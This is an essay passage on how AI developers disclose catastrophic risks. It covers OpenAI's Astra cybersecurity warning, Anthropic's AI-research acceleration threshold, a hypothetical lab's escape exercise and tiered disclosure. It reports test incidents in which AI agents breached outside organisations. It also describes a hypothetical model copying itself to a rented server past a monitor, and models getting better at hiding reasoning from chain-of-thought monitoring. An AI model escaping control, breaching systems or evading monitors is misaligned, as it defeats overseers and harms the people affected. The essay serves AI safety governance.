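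US intelligence agencies work under a narrower rule. Intelligence Community Directive 191 (2015) requires an agency to warn the intended victim when it acquires "credible and specific information" about an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone. The victim can be a foreigner, a group, or the people at a particular place. An agency can decline to give the warning on certain grounds, for instance if the victim already knows about the threat or if the warning would unduly endanger the agency's sources.

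A warning of this kind can be valuable even if it gets the date wrong. On 7 March 2024 the American embassy in Moscow warned of imminent attacks on large gatherings, including concerts, and advised Americans to avoid them for 48 hours. No such attack came in that time, but on 22 March gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall just outside the city. American officials said they had also passed the information to the Russian government under the duty-to-warn policy.

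An AI developer that followed Directive 191 would not disclose most catastrophic risks. The directive requires specific information, and a developer's test logs might be credible but rarely identify a particular victim, place or attacker. The directive also covers only intentional violence, which would probably exclude a loss of control. Requiring specific information makes sense for an agency that sifts through thousands of threats and wants to warn one person. It makes more sense for a developer to use specificity to decide whom to tell first. If its model finds a flaw in one company's software, the developer should tell that company the same day. If the danger has no particular victim, the developer should still warn people, because anyone could be harmed.

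Probability times magnitude needs a lower limit, though, because a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people comes to eight expected deaths, and such scenarios are easy to invent. Directive 191's other requirement, credibility, would screen out most of them. The developer should be able to point to something it has observed, such as a test result or a trend across models, that makes the danger more likely than an outsider would otherwise think. Larkfield's seven steps out of ten would qualify.

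### OpenAI and the Critical level

OpenAI's announcement about GPT-6 Astra is the clearest recent case of a company disclosing a possible danger before it was sure. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), and added that OpenAI had paused whatever internal work on the model did not meet strengthened controls. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework. In the 2025 version, it covers a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

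On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. Two days later, the company began releasing Astra to selected organisations.

OpenAI disclosed its doubt 25 days before it reached a firm conclusion, and it was right to do so. Outsiders had almost four weeks between hearing of the danger and the start of the release. If the company had waited for certainty, they would have had two days, which is too little time for a legislature or even a large hospital to respond.

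"Cannot rule out" is a weak claim that a developer could make about nearly any strong model. It becomes informative when the developer also says what it tested, what the results were, and what further result would settle the matter. The pause in internal work gave the phrase some weight, because OpenAI gave something up by pausing. But the public dates do not show when OpenAI's staff began to doubt that Astra was below the threshold, which might have been on 6 August or in June. The 25 days measure only how long the company took to become sure after it made the statement.

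Anthropic had met the same difficulty six months earlier. Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It had already promised to write a report on sabotage risks for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely only on subjective assessments of whether a model had crossed the threshold. This is a sensible trigger because a company owes people an explanation once it can no longer confidently rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, even if no one has established that it has.

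### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities. The new version's treatment of the research threshold is harder to praise. The threshold now concerns the speed of AI progress at the company, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, if AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. Anthropic has to apply the second test to what it will "observe or expect".

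Anthropic clarified in April that the threshold refers to progress in capabilities, not to how productive researchers feel. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the strongest internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. But the models were improving only about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025.

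Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had considerably sped up the company's research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that Anthropic had also given METR a confidential version of the report, in which the company was less certain. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the confidential figures that one indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

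METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low. It also judged it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by that date, though according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

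The public learned the rest mainly from documents for investors. In its first public prospectus, on 26 October, Anthropic said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November it said that it "may imminently meet" the definition. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 10 November, the company said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", as quoted in Pearl's *Anthropic Says Its Recursive Self-Improvement Alarm Has Been Triggered* (2026). It based this determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

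Trading began nine days later. By then the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, and Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed the story in Swedish. The steps Anthropic has planned for this stage are better described as a work programme than as the emergency measures that "activated" could suggest. They include ambitious security research, recording critical AI development so that staff can see what the models are doing, and more thorough tests of the models' alignment.

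On 9 November, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Some readers thought this contradicted the prospectus. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card covers one model and the prospectus covers where the company expects its research to go.

Anthropic deserves credit for declaring the acceleration imminent based on what it expected, without first proving that it was present. It admitted in the prospectus that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A benchmark can only show that research has become faster once that research has produced a model, so a company that waits for the benchmark will always find out late.

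Anthropic's way of telling people was less impressive. Zinner looked for a separate announcement in its newsroom and on its policy page and found none. The company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post from five days before the filing, in which co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" on where Anthropic stood against its policy. So the finding came out before the explanation, in a document read mainly by people thinking of buying shares.

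The share sale may have determined when Anthropic corrected the passage. A company selling stock in the United States is liable for leaving material facts out of its prospectus, so Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to make the correction before the sale. Or Anthropic may have changed its mind between 2 and 10 November, perhaps after METR published its findings. Both explanations fit the public record. If the first is right, investors got this news on time because the law protects them, and the rest of the public benefited only incidentally.

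### A line that nobody can see clearly

Not everyone accepts that Anthropic is near its threshold. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports that David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind were sceptical of METR's results. The sceptics' complaints included a lack of empirical rigour, largely because of Anthropic's redactions, and Anthropic's spending on computing power, which they said was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Holtz and Krier work for Anthropic's competitors, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

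The second complaint is about the definition, under which an acceleration that came from buying more chips would not count. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. That answers only part of the objection, because companies also use chips to run experiments, and more experiments could speed up research even if training runs stayed the same size. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

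Even with all the evidence, the number would be uncertain enough that two careful people could disagree about it for months. METR's 95% confidence interval for the growth in benchmark scores runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate, which includes the threshold of 2. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

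To make a decision such as whether to halt training, a company may have to judge whether it has crossed the threshold, but it can disclose its uncertainty without making that judgment. Anthropic could have published its August sentence about plausibly exceeding a factor of 2 unchanged, without naming a model or revealing a method. People would then have learned in August what METR told the public in November. A false alarm might have embarrassed the company or encouraged rivals to hurry. But Anthropic believed "plausibly 2", and readers who saw only "not yet" got a more reassuring picture than the company had.

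### How soon

A developer can usually say *that* it is worried long before it can say exactly *why*, so it makes sense to set separate deadlines for the two. The first notice can be short: what kind of danger, how likely the developer thinks it is, roughly when, and what it will do next. The evidence can follow. Anthropic has arguably done this with incidents. It announced in July that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), it told investors in October that sessions in which four models reached outside systems had lasted between 10 and 34 hours. (The newspaper described these incidents as previously undisclosed, which seems doubtful, since at least some of them look like the ones Anthropic announced in July.)

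A developer should give its first notice before it takes its next step that is hard to undo. At Larkfield that step is the start of training on 22 March, so a notice on 20 March would be in time and one on 30 March would be late, although both fall within a month of Larkfield forming its belief. A fixed number of days can't account for when that step happens. Fixed deadlines are still useful as a maximum because they are easy to enforce, and statutes now set some for reporting incidents.

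Anthropic's new rule on internal use would supply a natural deadline for disclosure. According to Freedom Bunker, the company now waits 14 days before letting any newly trained model that advances the frontier help with research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. He intends the time for studying the model, but the developer could also use it to tell the public what it has found, so that people can object before the model starts helping to build its successor. Fourteen days is plenty of time for a first notice, though short for an outside review.

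A developer has good reasons to wait a little before giving notice. A researcher may have misread a log, and people will ignore a company's third warning if it has retracted the first two. But checking a log takes days, and rarely as long as three months. The developer can also state its doubt in the notice, as OpenAI did on 7 August.

### What the delays in 2026 measure

The hacking incidents of 2026 give some idea of how fast developers can publish. Most publication dates in the table come from KTVU. The other dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage of it. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic's incidents went back to April. A dash means these accounts give no date.

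| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | from April | by 30 July, after staff reviewed 141,000 test runs | – | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | May | – | – | 18 September |

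OpenAI published its first notice one day after it found that its agents had probably carried out the attack. This shows that a large company can write and approve such a notice within a day, at least when the victim has already gone public and staying silent would achieve little.

Anthropic took about three to four months from the earliest incident to disclose the breaches. Most of that time probably passed before anyone at the company noticed them, because staff found them by reviewing old test runs. If so, the delay reflects how closely Anthropic was watching its models more than how candid it was. The reason for the delay makes no difference to the three organisations affected.

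Google's delay of roughly four months looks worse, because the company disclosed the breaches only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. It may have known since May, or it may have learned of them in September. Outsiders can't tell which without the date of discovery, so developers should publish that date with every incident. The table can't include incidents that no victim, reviewer or journalist found, so typical delays may well be longer than the ones it lists.

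None of this shows how long developers withhold their *beliefs*. An incident leaves logs and usually a victim who may notice and complain, but a forecast leaves neither. A company might report every breach the next morning, and so appear to have an excellent record on incidents, while withholding a frightening forecast for a year.

Anthropic's August estimate is a rare case in which outsiders can tell both when a developer made an estimate and when the public learned of it. By the end of August, the company had written that it might plausibly have passed a factor of 2. The public learned this at least nine weeks later, when METR published its review on 5 November. OpenAI took only a day in the Hugging Face case. Outsiders can measure Anthropic's delay only because METR had read the confidential version and was free to say that it differed from the public one.

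## What to disclose and to whom

Anthropic's August estimate was a single number, and few people could have done much with it even if they had seen it at the time. To respond to a warning, people need to know what the danger is, how it might reach them and what the company intends to do about it. For Larkfield's escape exercise, a full disclosure might cover six things:

1. What the model can do: it completed seven steps, and its predecessor completed four.
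2. How the company uses it: forty engineers let it edit the code that trains its successor, for up to six hours at a time without supervision.
3. How the harm would come about: a model with this access might copy itself to a rented server, where Larkfield could not switch it off.
4. What safeguards exist and how Larkfield tested them: a second model watches the first and alerts staff, and it missed 3 of 50 staged escape attempts.
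5. What the company will do next: the training that supplies the missing skill starts on 22 March, unless the monitor fails a harder test first.
6. What others should do: companies that rent out AI chips should check who is behind new accounts.

Readers need the earlier items to judge the later ones. For example, a monitor that looks for copied files doesn't help if the most likely harm is the model hiding a flaw in its successor's training code.

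### The model inside the company

Charnock and colleagues have written a detailed set of questions about internally deployed models. A model belongs to this group if it does privileged work, which includes AI research, generating training data, engineering, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining the systems on which the company builds and runs its models.

They propose fifteen questions in four categories. The table gives a sample, with the main benefits and costs they see in answering.

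| Category | Sample questions | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models score on public benchmarks relevant to automating AI research? What share of the computing power for running models goes to internal ones? | Outsiders can spot jumps in ability and judge the pace of progress | Rivals learn about strategy and may speed up, and the tests can be burdensome |
| Usage | Do models work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review? | Outsiders can estimate how bad an internal accident might be | Rivals learn how the company works, and high autonomy may attract criticism |
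| Safety mitigations | What safeguards are in place? Has the developer tested whether the model can consistently fool its monitors? | Outsiders gain assurance and can find weaknesses | Attackers or a misaligned model could learn how to evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Which uses are prohibited? Who has access? | Outsiders can judge whether the company has prepared for major threats, including misuse by insiders | Poor practices embarrass the company, which may then avoid looking for them |

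Charnock and colleagues believe developers can keep most of these drawbacks small by publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted reviewers. Anthropic has already published one such summary, reporting that its model Mythos Preview gave staff an average fourfold gain in productivity. This gives outsiders some idea of the pace without revealing how the company divides its chips. Developers would report whenever their internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days, because an internal model can keep changing and has no release date to prompt a report.

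Summaries don't help much with the drawback in the last row. A company that expects to publish its failings has a reason not to look for them, and if it never looks, it has nothing to summarise. Charnock and colleagues suggest that reviewers could agree to keep such findings confidential. That would probably make companies more open with reviewers, but the public would then know least about the companies with the worst practices.

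Charnock and colleagues based their proposed list on earlier research and on what developers already publish. They did not measure whether companies that answer such questions have fewer accidents, or how much staff time the answers take. Their best examples of openness improving safety are cases of private access. For instance, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. That is good evidence for giving reviewers access, but weaker evidence for publishing reports.

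Some writers concede that outsiders may be unable to verify what a developer reports, but still think developers have little incentive to mislead, because regulators can later use the published record. This seems optimistic, since a record deters a company from misleading only if someone can eventually compare it with the facts.

For companies that won't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues picked four questions that they think offer a large benefit for little burden:

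- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond;
- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones;
- what safeguards are in place;
- what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how.

If a developer believes a dangerous capability is near, the most urgent of these to disclose is surely the difference between its internal and public models, because outsiders can test only the public ones. None of the fifteen questions covers how a model could cause a catastrophe or what outsiders should do to prepare. Larkfield would have to add both, because without them a hospital can't tell whether the danger is an epidemic or an attack on its computers.

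### Weakening safeguards and unverifiable plans

A list of safeguards goes out of date quickly, so a developer should also disclose which ones it expects to fail. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) is a good example. OpenAI relies partly on reading its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. The paper studies how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. If models get better at either, their written reasoning becomes a poorer guide to what they are doing.

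OpenAI found that models get better at reasoning without writing it out as they get better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also increase their control over what they write. The measures of both abilities are imperfect proxies, but OpenAI concluded that its models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. Publishing that conclusion lets anyone who relies on this monitoring start looking for a replacement.

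Plans are harder for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post about Anthropic's training delay, asks how anyone outside the company would know it had happened. Outsiders had not seen the original start date in November and will not see the training begin. The blogger accepts that the schedule probably changed, because Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A developer could reduce the doubt by giving an outside reviewer the dates of its major training runs before it has any reason to change them.

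*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a stronger check. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research. If that company announced a slowdown, the share used for capabilities research should fall.

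Charnock and colleagues worry that publishing such figures could make a race worse, because rivals who see a company shift computing power to internal research may hurry to do the same. That could well happen if the share going to internal research rises. But a company that fears its rivals are racing could also use the figures to see when they aren't, which it now has to guess.

### The four measures of 2024

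Charnock and colleagues mainly want regular reports. In October 2024, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo had called in TIME for developers to announce major new capabilities publicly as soon as they see them. This was one of four measures they proposed, which companies and lawmakers have adopted very unevenly.

Developers have sometimes voluntarily announced capabilities before release, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The quarterly summaries of internal risks that California and New York's RAISE Act require go to officials rather than the public.

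Ball and Kokotajlo also wanted companies to publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which it first published before the article appeared, and Anthropic does it in its constitution for Claude.

Their third proposal was that companies publish safety cases, which are arguments that a model will not cause a catastrophe, so that other scientists could criticise them. Anthropic's risk reports come close to this, but the company redacts much of the evidence a critic would need. Their last proposal was to protect whistleblowers, as California law now does for some employees.

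So the announcement of new capabilities, which matters most for models that nobody outside can test, still depends largely on each company's goodwill.

### Disclosing the pace of progress

Pachocki's essay on perplexity, which OpenAI published on 22 November, is a different kind of disclosure. It gives the public a measure of how fast the company's models are improving before anyone knows which dangerous capabilities will result.

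The measure works as follows. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, or token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. A perfect predictor would score 0. Assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, anyone can convert a score *L* back into a typical probability (strictly, a geometric mean) by calculating *e*^(−*L*):

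| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began settling open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects new capabilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% |

It is hard to predict from a model's score what it will be able to do. The model behind the original ChatGPT scored only about ten percentage points lower than one that answers questions mathematicians had long been stuck on. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

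According to Free Press Journal, a footnote to Pachocki's essay describes a steep acceleration in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. This attribution matters for thresholds such as Anthropic's, which depend on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

The essay is much vaguer about what should follow. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can monitor their models better. But he set no first limit or date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. He suggested a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as a possible milestone. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes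 that he did not specify how to measure this milestone or who would verify it.

The figures miss a lot of progress. Mint's *Explained* reproduces Pachocki's own list of weaknesses, including that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models drastically more capable without improving their score. Mowshowitz observes that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so someone watching only this number would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

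Another difficulty on Pachocki's list is that no model can reach zero loss, because some text is inherently unpredictable, and nobody knows how low loss can go. As models approach that limit, smaller improvements in loss will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. Loss could therefore be improving most slowly when progress is most dangerous.

These are reasons to publish other measures as well, and the essay has already led others to publish. Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which outsiders can compare directly with OpenAI's figures because Microsoft used the same test data and split text into tokens the same way. To use the data, Microsoft needed OpenAI's permission, which it got. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set as a fixed sample of company code, so most outsiders can't repeat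 the measurement.

Anthropic followed on 4 December with Kaplan's (2026) *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own curve and called loss (another name for log-perplexity) an excellent research tool, but one with drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Mowshowitz had feared that securities law would keep Anthropic silent until its post-listing quiet period ended on 14 December, but the company published before then. Pachocki had accepted that his figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, and within two weeks two of those competitors had disclosed their own positions.

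### Different details for different people

The usual approach is *tiered disclosure*, in which a developer gives different recipients different levels of detail. Almost anyone can safely see a loss curve, but test logs from a biological weapons evaluation aren't safe to share that widely.

Under Kolt and colleagues' framework, only governments receive information about development, such as a model's architecture, training data and upcoming training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts all receive information about risks and safeguards, including safety test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and near misses.

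Kolt and colleagues say that a government agency receiving disclosures should be able to keep secrets, understand the technical material, act on what it learns and remain impartial. Few agencies have all four qualities, and Kolt and colleagues admit that governments will need time and talent to acquire them. They suggest sending each agency the information relevant to its work, such as biological findings to a biosecurity agency.

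Under the principle of reciprocity, other developers receive information only if they contribute it. This rewards companies for joining and stops free riders. It works well for research on safeguards, which costs money to produce, but badly for urgent warnings, because an attacker can use whichever company's model has the weakest protection, and that company may well have never joined. A developer should therefore send urgent warnings to every rival that could have the same problem.

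Some information belongs in both of the framework's groups. Kolt and colleagues give the example of advanced alignment techniques, which reduce risk but are also part of what makes a model capable. They don't precisely define the boundary between the groups. The framework's recipients are governments, developers and experts, so a developer also needs to decide what to disclose to everyone else.

Charnock and colleagues include a public report, but for now they let companies decide what goes in it. This is risky because the public version can be more reassuring than the confidential one, as happened with Anthropic's August report. A public version can leave out methods, names and raw data, but readers of either version should reach the same belief about how serious the danger is.

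### A biological weapons finding

Suppose Larkfield tests whether its unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon. It recruits 60 volunteers with biology degrees and no experience of dangerous pathogens. Half of them use the model and half use only a search engine. Each volunteer writes a plan for part of the work, and experts mark the plans without knowing who used the model. Fifteen of the 30 volunteers with the model produce a workable plan, compared with four of the 30 without it.

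The model evidently gives real help in planning a weapon, although the volunteers never entered a laboratory, so their workable plans don't show that they could have built one. Larkfield had planned to open the model to 400 more employees in ten days.

The employees who already use the model should hear first, on the same day, because they can act immediately. They need to know that the model has a dangerous biological capability, that Larkfield has restricted access, and whom to call if they see unusual requests or signs of theft. The rest of the staff should get at least what the public will get, and get it before the public does. They don't need to know which pathogen the test involved. (Whether staff may discuss the finding outside the company is a separate matter.)

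Larkfield should give the government nearly everything within a day or so: the pathogen's name, the tasks, the transcripts, the places where the safeguards failed and how it protects the model's weights. Officials can then ask DNA synthesis companies to watch for particular sequences, a request Larkfield can't safely make in public. They can also have other developers' models tested for the same ability. Foreign health ministries would face the same epidemic, so they need enough detail to prepare, though probably not the transcripts.

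Outside reviewers need access to the model itself, with and without its safeguards, because a written report would only let them check Larkfield's reasoning. They don't all need the hazardous material. Two or three biosecurity specialists could examine the plans in a secure room, while a statistician checks the trial's design with the names of the pathogens blanked out. The statistician might notice that the volunteers using the model had twice as long to work, which would make the result much less alarming. Larkfield should agree beforehand that reviewers may publish their conclusions, including any that disagree with its own.

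Rival developers should get a short warning that a model of roughly this strength gave substantial help, and a description of any safeguard that worked. They can run their own tests without seeing Larkfield's.

The public notice should come before those 400 employees get access, even if the reviewers haven't finished. It would say that an unreleased model substantially helped people without specialist training to plan part of a biological weapon. It would describe the trial in general terms, give the result as 15 out of 30 compared with 4 out of 30, and state that nobody made anything. It would also say who can still use the model, what protects it, when the reviewers will report, and what Larkfield will do if they confirm the finding.

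The notice should omit the pathogen, the tasks and the prompts. An attacker probably couldn't use the two scores, but thieves would learn from the announcement that Larkfield has something worth stealing. That is a good reason to secure the weights before the announcement, and ten days should be enough to do that or to postpone the wider access.

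## How precisely to state the reasons for high risk

After a developer has removed the dangerous details from a disclosure, it still has to choose how precisely to state everything else. Larkfield's public notice about biological weapons left out the pathogen but gave the two scores from the trial. The company could have written instead that its model "raises serious biological concerns", which would also have been true but too vague for anyone outside the company to dispute.

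### One warning at six levels of precision

Larkfield could warn people about its escape exercise in any of these ways, from vaguest to most precise:

| Level | What Larkfield writes |
|---|---|
| Bare assertion | Our next model could be very dangerous. |
| Verbal likelihood | It is unlikely, but quite possible, that our next model will escape our control. |
| Numerical probability with a time span | We think there is a 5% chance that a copy of the model will be running outside our control before the end of June. |
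| Causal account | The model edits our training code for up to six hours without supervision. Once it can keep its place in long tasks, it could rent a server, copy itself there and keep running, if our monitor missed the attempt. |
| Evidence and methods | The current model completed seven steps of a ten-step escape exercise. Our monitor missed 3 of 50 staged attempts. Five employees read the logs separately and gave chances from 1% to 15%, with a median of 5%. |
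| Material others can check | An outside reviewer has the logs, has rerun the exercise and may publish its conclusions. Anyone can download a harmless version of the test. |

The bare claim that a model "could" escape can hardly be wrong, because it holds even if the model never escapes. If Larkfield gives a probability, people can compare it with a rival's estimate of 0.5% and ask why the two differ tenfold. If it also explains how an escape could happen, companies that rent out servers will know what to look for.

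Readers can use the evidence to disagree with Larkfield. Missing 3 of 50 attempts is a 6% failure rate, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. So a reader might reasonably think 5% is too optimistic. Someone who reruns the test might find a bigger problem, such as a staged attempt much clumsier than a real one would be.

Developers who explain why they think a risk is high should also state its probability, because a good story makes an event seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group's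 estimates were about three times as high, although two events can't be more likely together than one of them is alone. A vivid description of a model renting its own server could likewise lead people to overestimate the chance of it happening.

Larkfield's first notice should contain at least a numerical estimate of how likely an escape is and an explanation of how it would happen. The people deciding whether to start the training on 22 March must already have some idea of both.

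### Words and numbers

People who agree on a word can mean very different things by it. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was in charge of such estimates at the CIA, had meant about a 65% chance. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase with him what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

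Climate scientists have tried to solve this problem by defining their terms. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "very likely" means a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" means one below 10%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues gave sentences from these reports to 223 people and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind (*Psychological Science*, 2009). The readers' estimates were too close to 50% at both ends of the scale, even when they had the panel's table of definitions.

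In 2014 Budescu's group published a larger version of the experiment, with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Some participants saw the numerical range next to the phrase, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Their estimates were closer to the intended meaning, and they distinguished better between phrases, though many still missed the panel's range. So a developer that uses words for probabilities should print the numbers beside them every time, not just in a glossary.

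Developers may worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and her colleagues tested how stating uncertainty affects trust in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website (*PNAS*, 2020). Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, some with a numerical range and others with a statement that the true value might be higher or lower. Trust in the figures and their source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words. But these figures described ordinary facts about the present, and people may react differently to a company that puts the chance of a disaster at 1% to 15%.

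A more serious objection is that numbers make developers seem to know more than they do. No AI system has permanently escaped human control, so there are no past cases from which to calculate how often this happens. Larkfield's 5% comes from five people's guesses, but in a headline it will look like a measurement, much as readers of a newspaper caption could mistake Hubinger's personal estimate for Anthropic's.

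The objection is right about how people misread numbers. But if Larkfield uses vague words instead, it will still act on its guess when it decides whether to start training, and the public won't know what the guess was. Larkfield can give the figure and explain that it is a judgment, who made it, and how much they disagreed. It can also publish forecasts that people can soon check, such as an 80% chance that the next model completes at least eight steps. If it publishes twenty of these, people can count how many came true before deciding how seriously to take its guess about escape.

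In its November study of Anthropic, METR gave a numerical estimate and was honest about its uncertainty, putting an interval around the number. It also explained the result without statistics, saying that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025 (quoted in Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

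### A colour chart and a particle collider

The United States used a very imprecise public warning for nine years. In March 2002, after the September 11 attacks, the government introduced a five-colour chart for the danger of terrorism, from green (low) to red (severe), and it kept the national level at yellow or orange throughout. When it raised the level to orange, the government usually gave little explanation, because the reasons were secret, and advised people to be vigilant, so ordinary people could do nothing at orange that they couldn't also do at yellow.

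In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded threat levels with alerts that were supposed to describe the threat, recommend steps and carry an expiry date. It then issued no alerts for more than four years. In December 2015 it added a looser category, the bulletin, for general trends. This suggests that a strict format can keep an agency from warning the public when it has only vague worries. A developer that has a vague worry and no number yet should be able to say so, provided it also says what it is doing to find out more.

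Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, did much better in 2008. They were about to switch on the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together, and some people feared that it would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN published a safety review by John Ellis and four other physicists, and anyone with a calculator can follow its central argument:

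1. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, cause collisions as energetic as the collider's if they carry at least 10¹⁷ electronvolts.
2. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of these rays hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second.
3. The Earth has a surface of about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres and has existed for about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so more than 3 × 10²² of these rays have hit it.
4. The collider was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions. Nature has therefore run the whole experiment more than 100,000 times on this planet, which is still here.

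This argument has a gap. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, but one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. Because the reasoning was public, physicists could see the gap and work on it. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano showed that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes, and many such stars have survived for a very long time.

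CERN employed most of the scientists who wrote the review, and it wanted to run its collider. This conflict of interest matters less than usual because other scientists had measured the cosmic rays. AI developers can't make such a strong argument, because no natural process has already tested their models 100,000 times, but they can explain their reasoning just as openly.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg added a useful warning in "Probing the Improbable" (2010), in which the collider was their main example. When an argument concludes that a risk is tiny, the chance that the argument itself is wrong may be much larger than the risk it calculates. The full probability of disaster is

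P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

A safety report that gives only the first half of this sum can be very misleading.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

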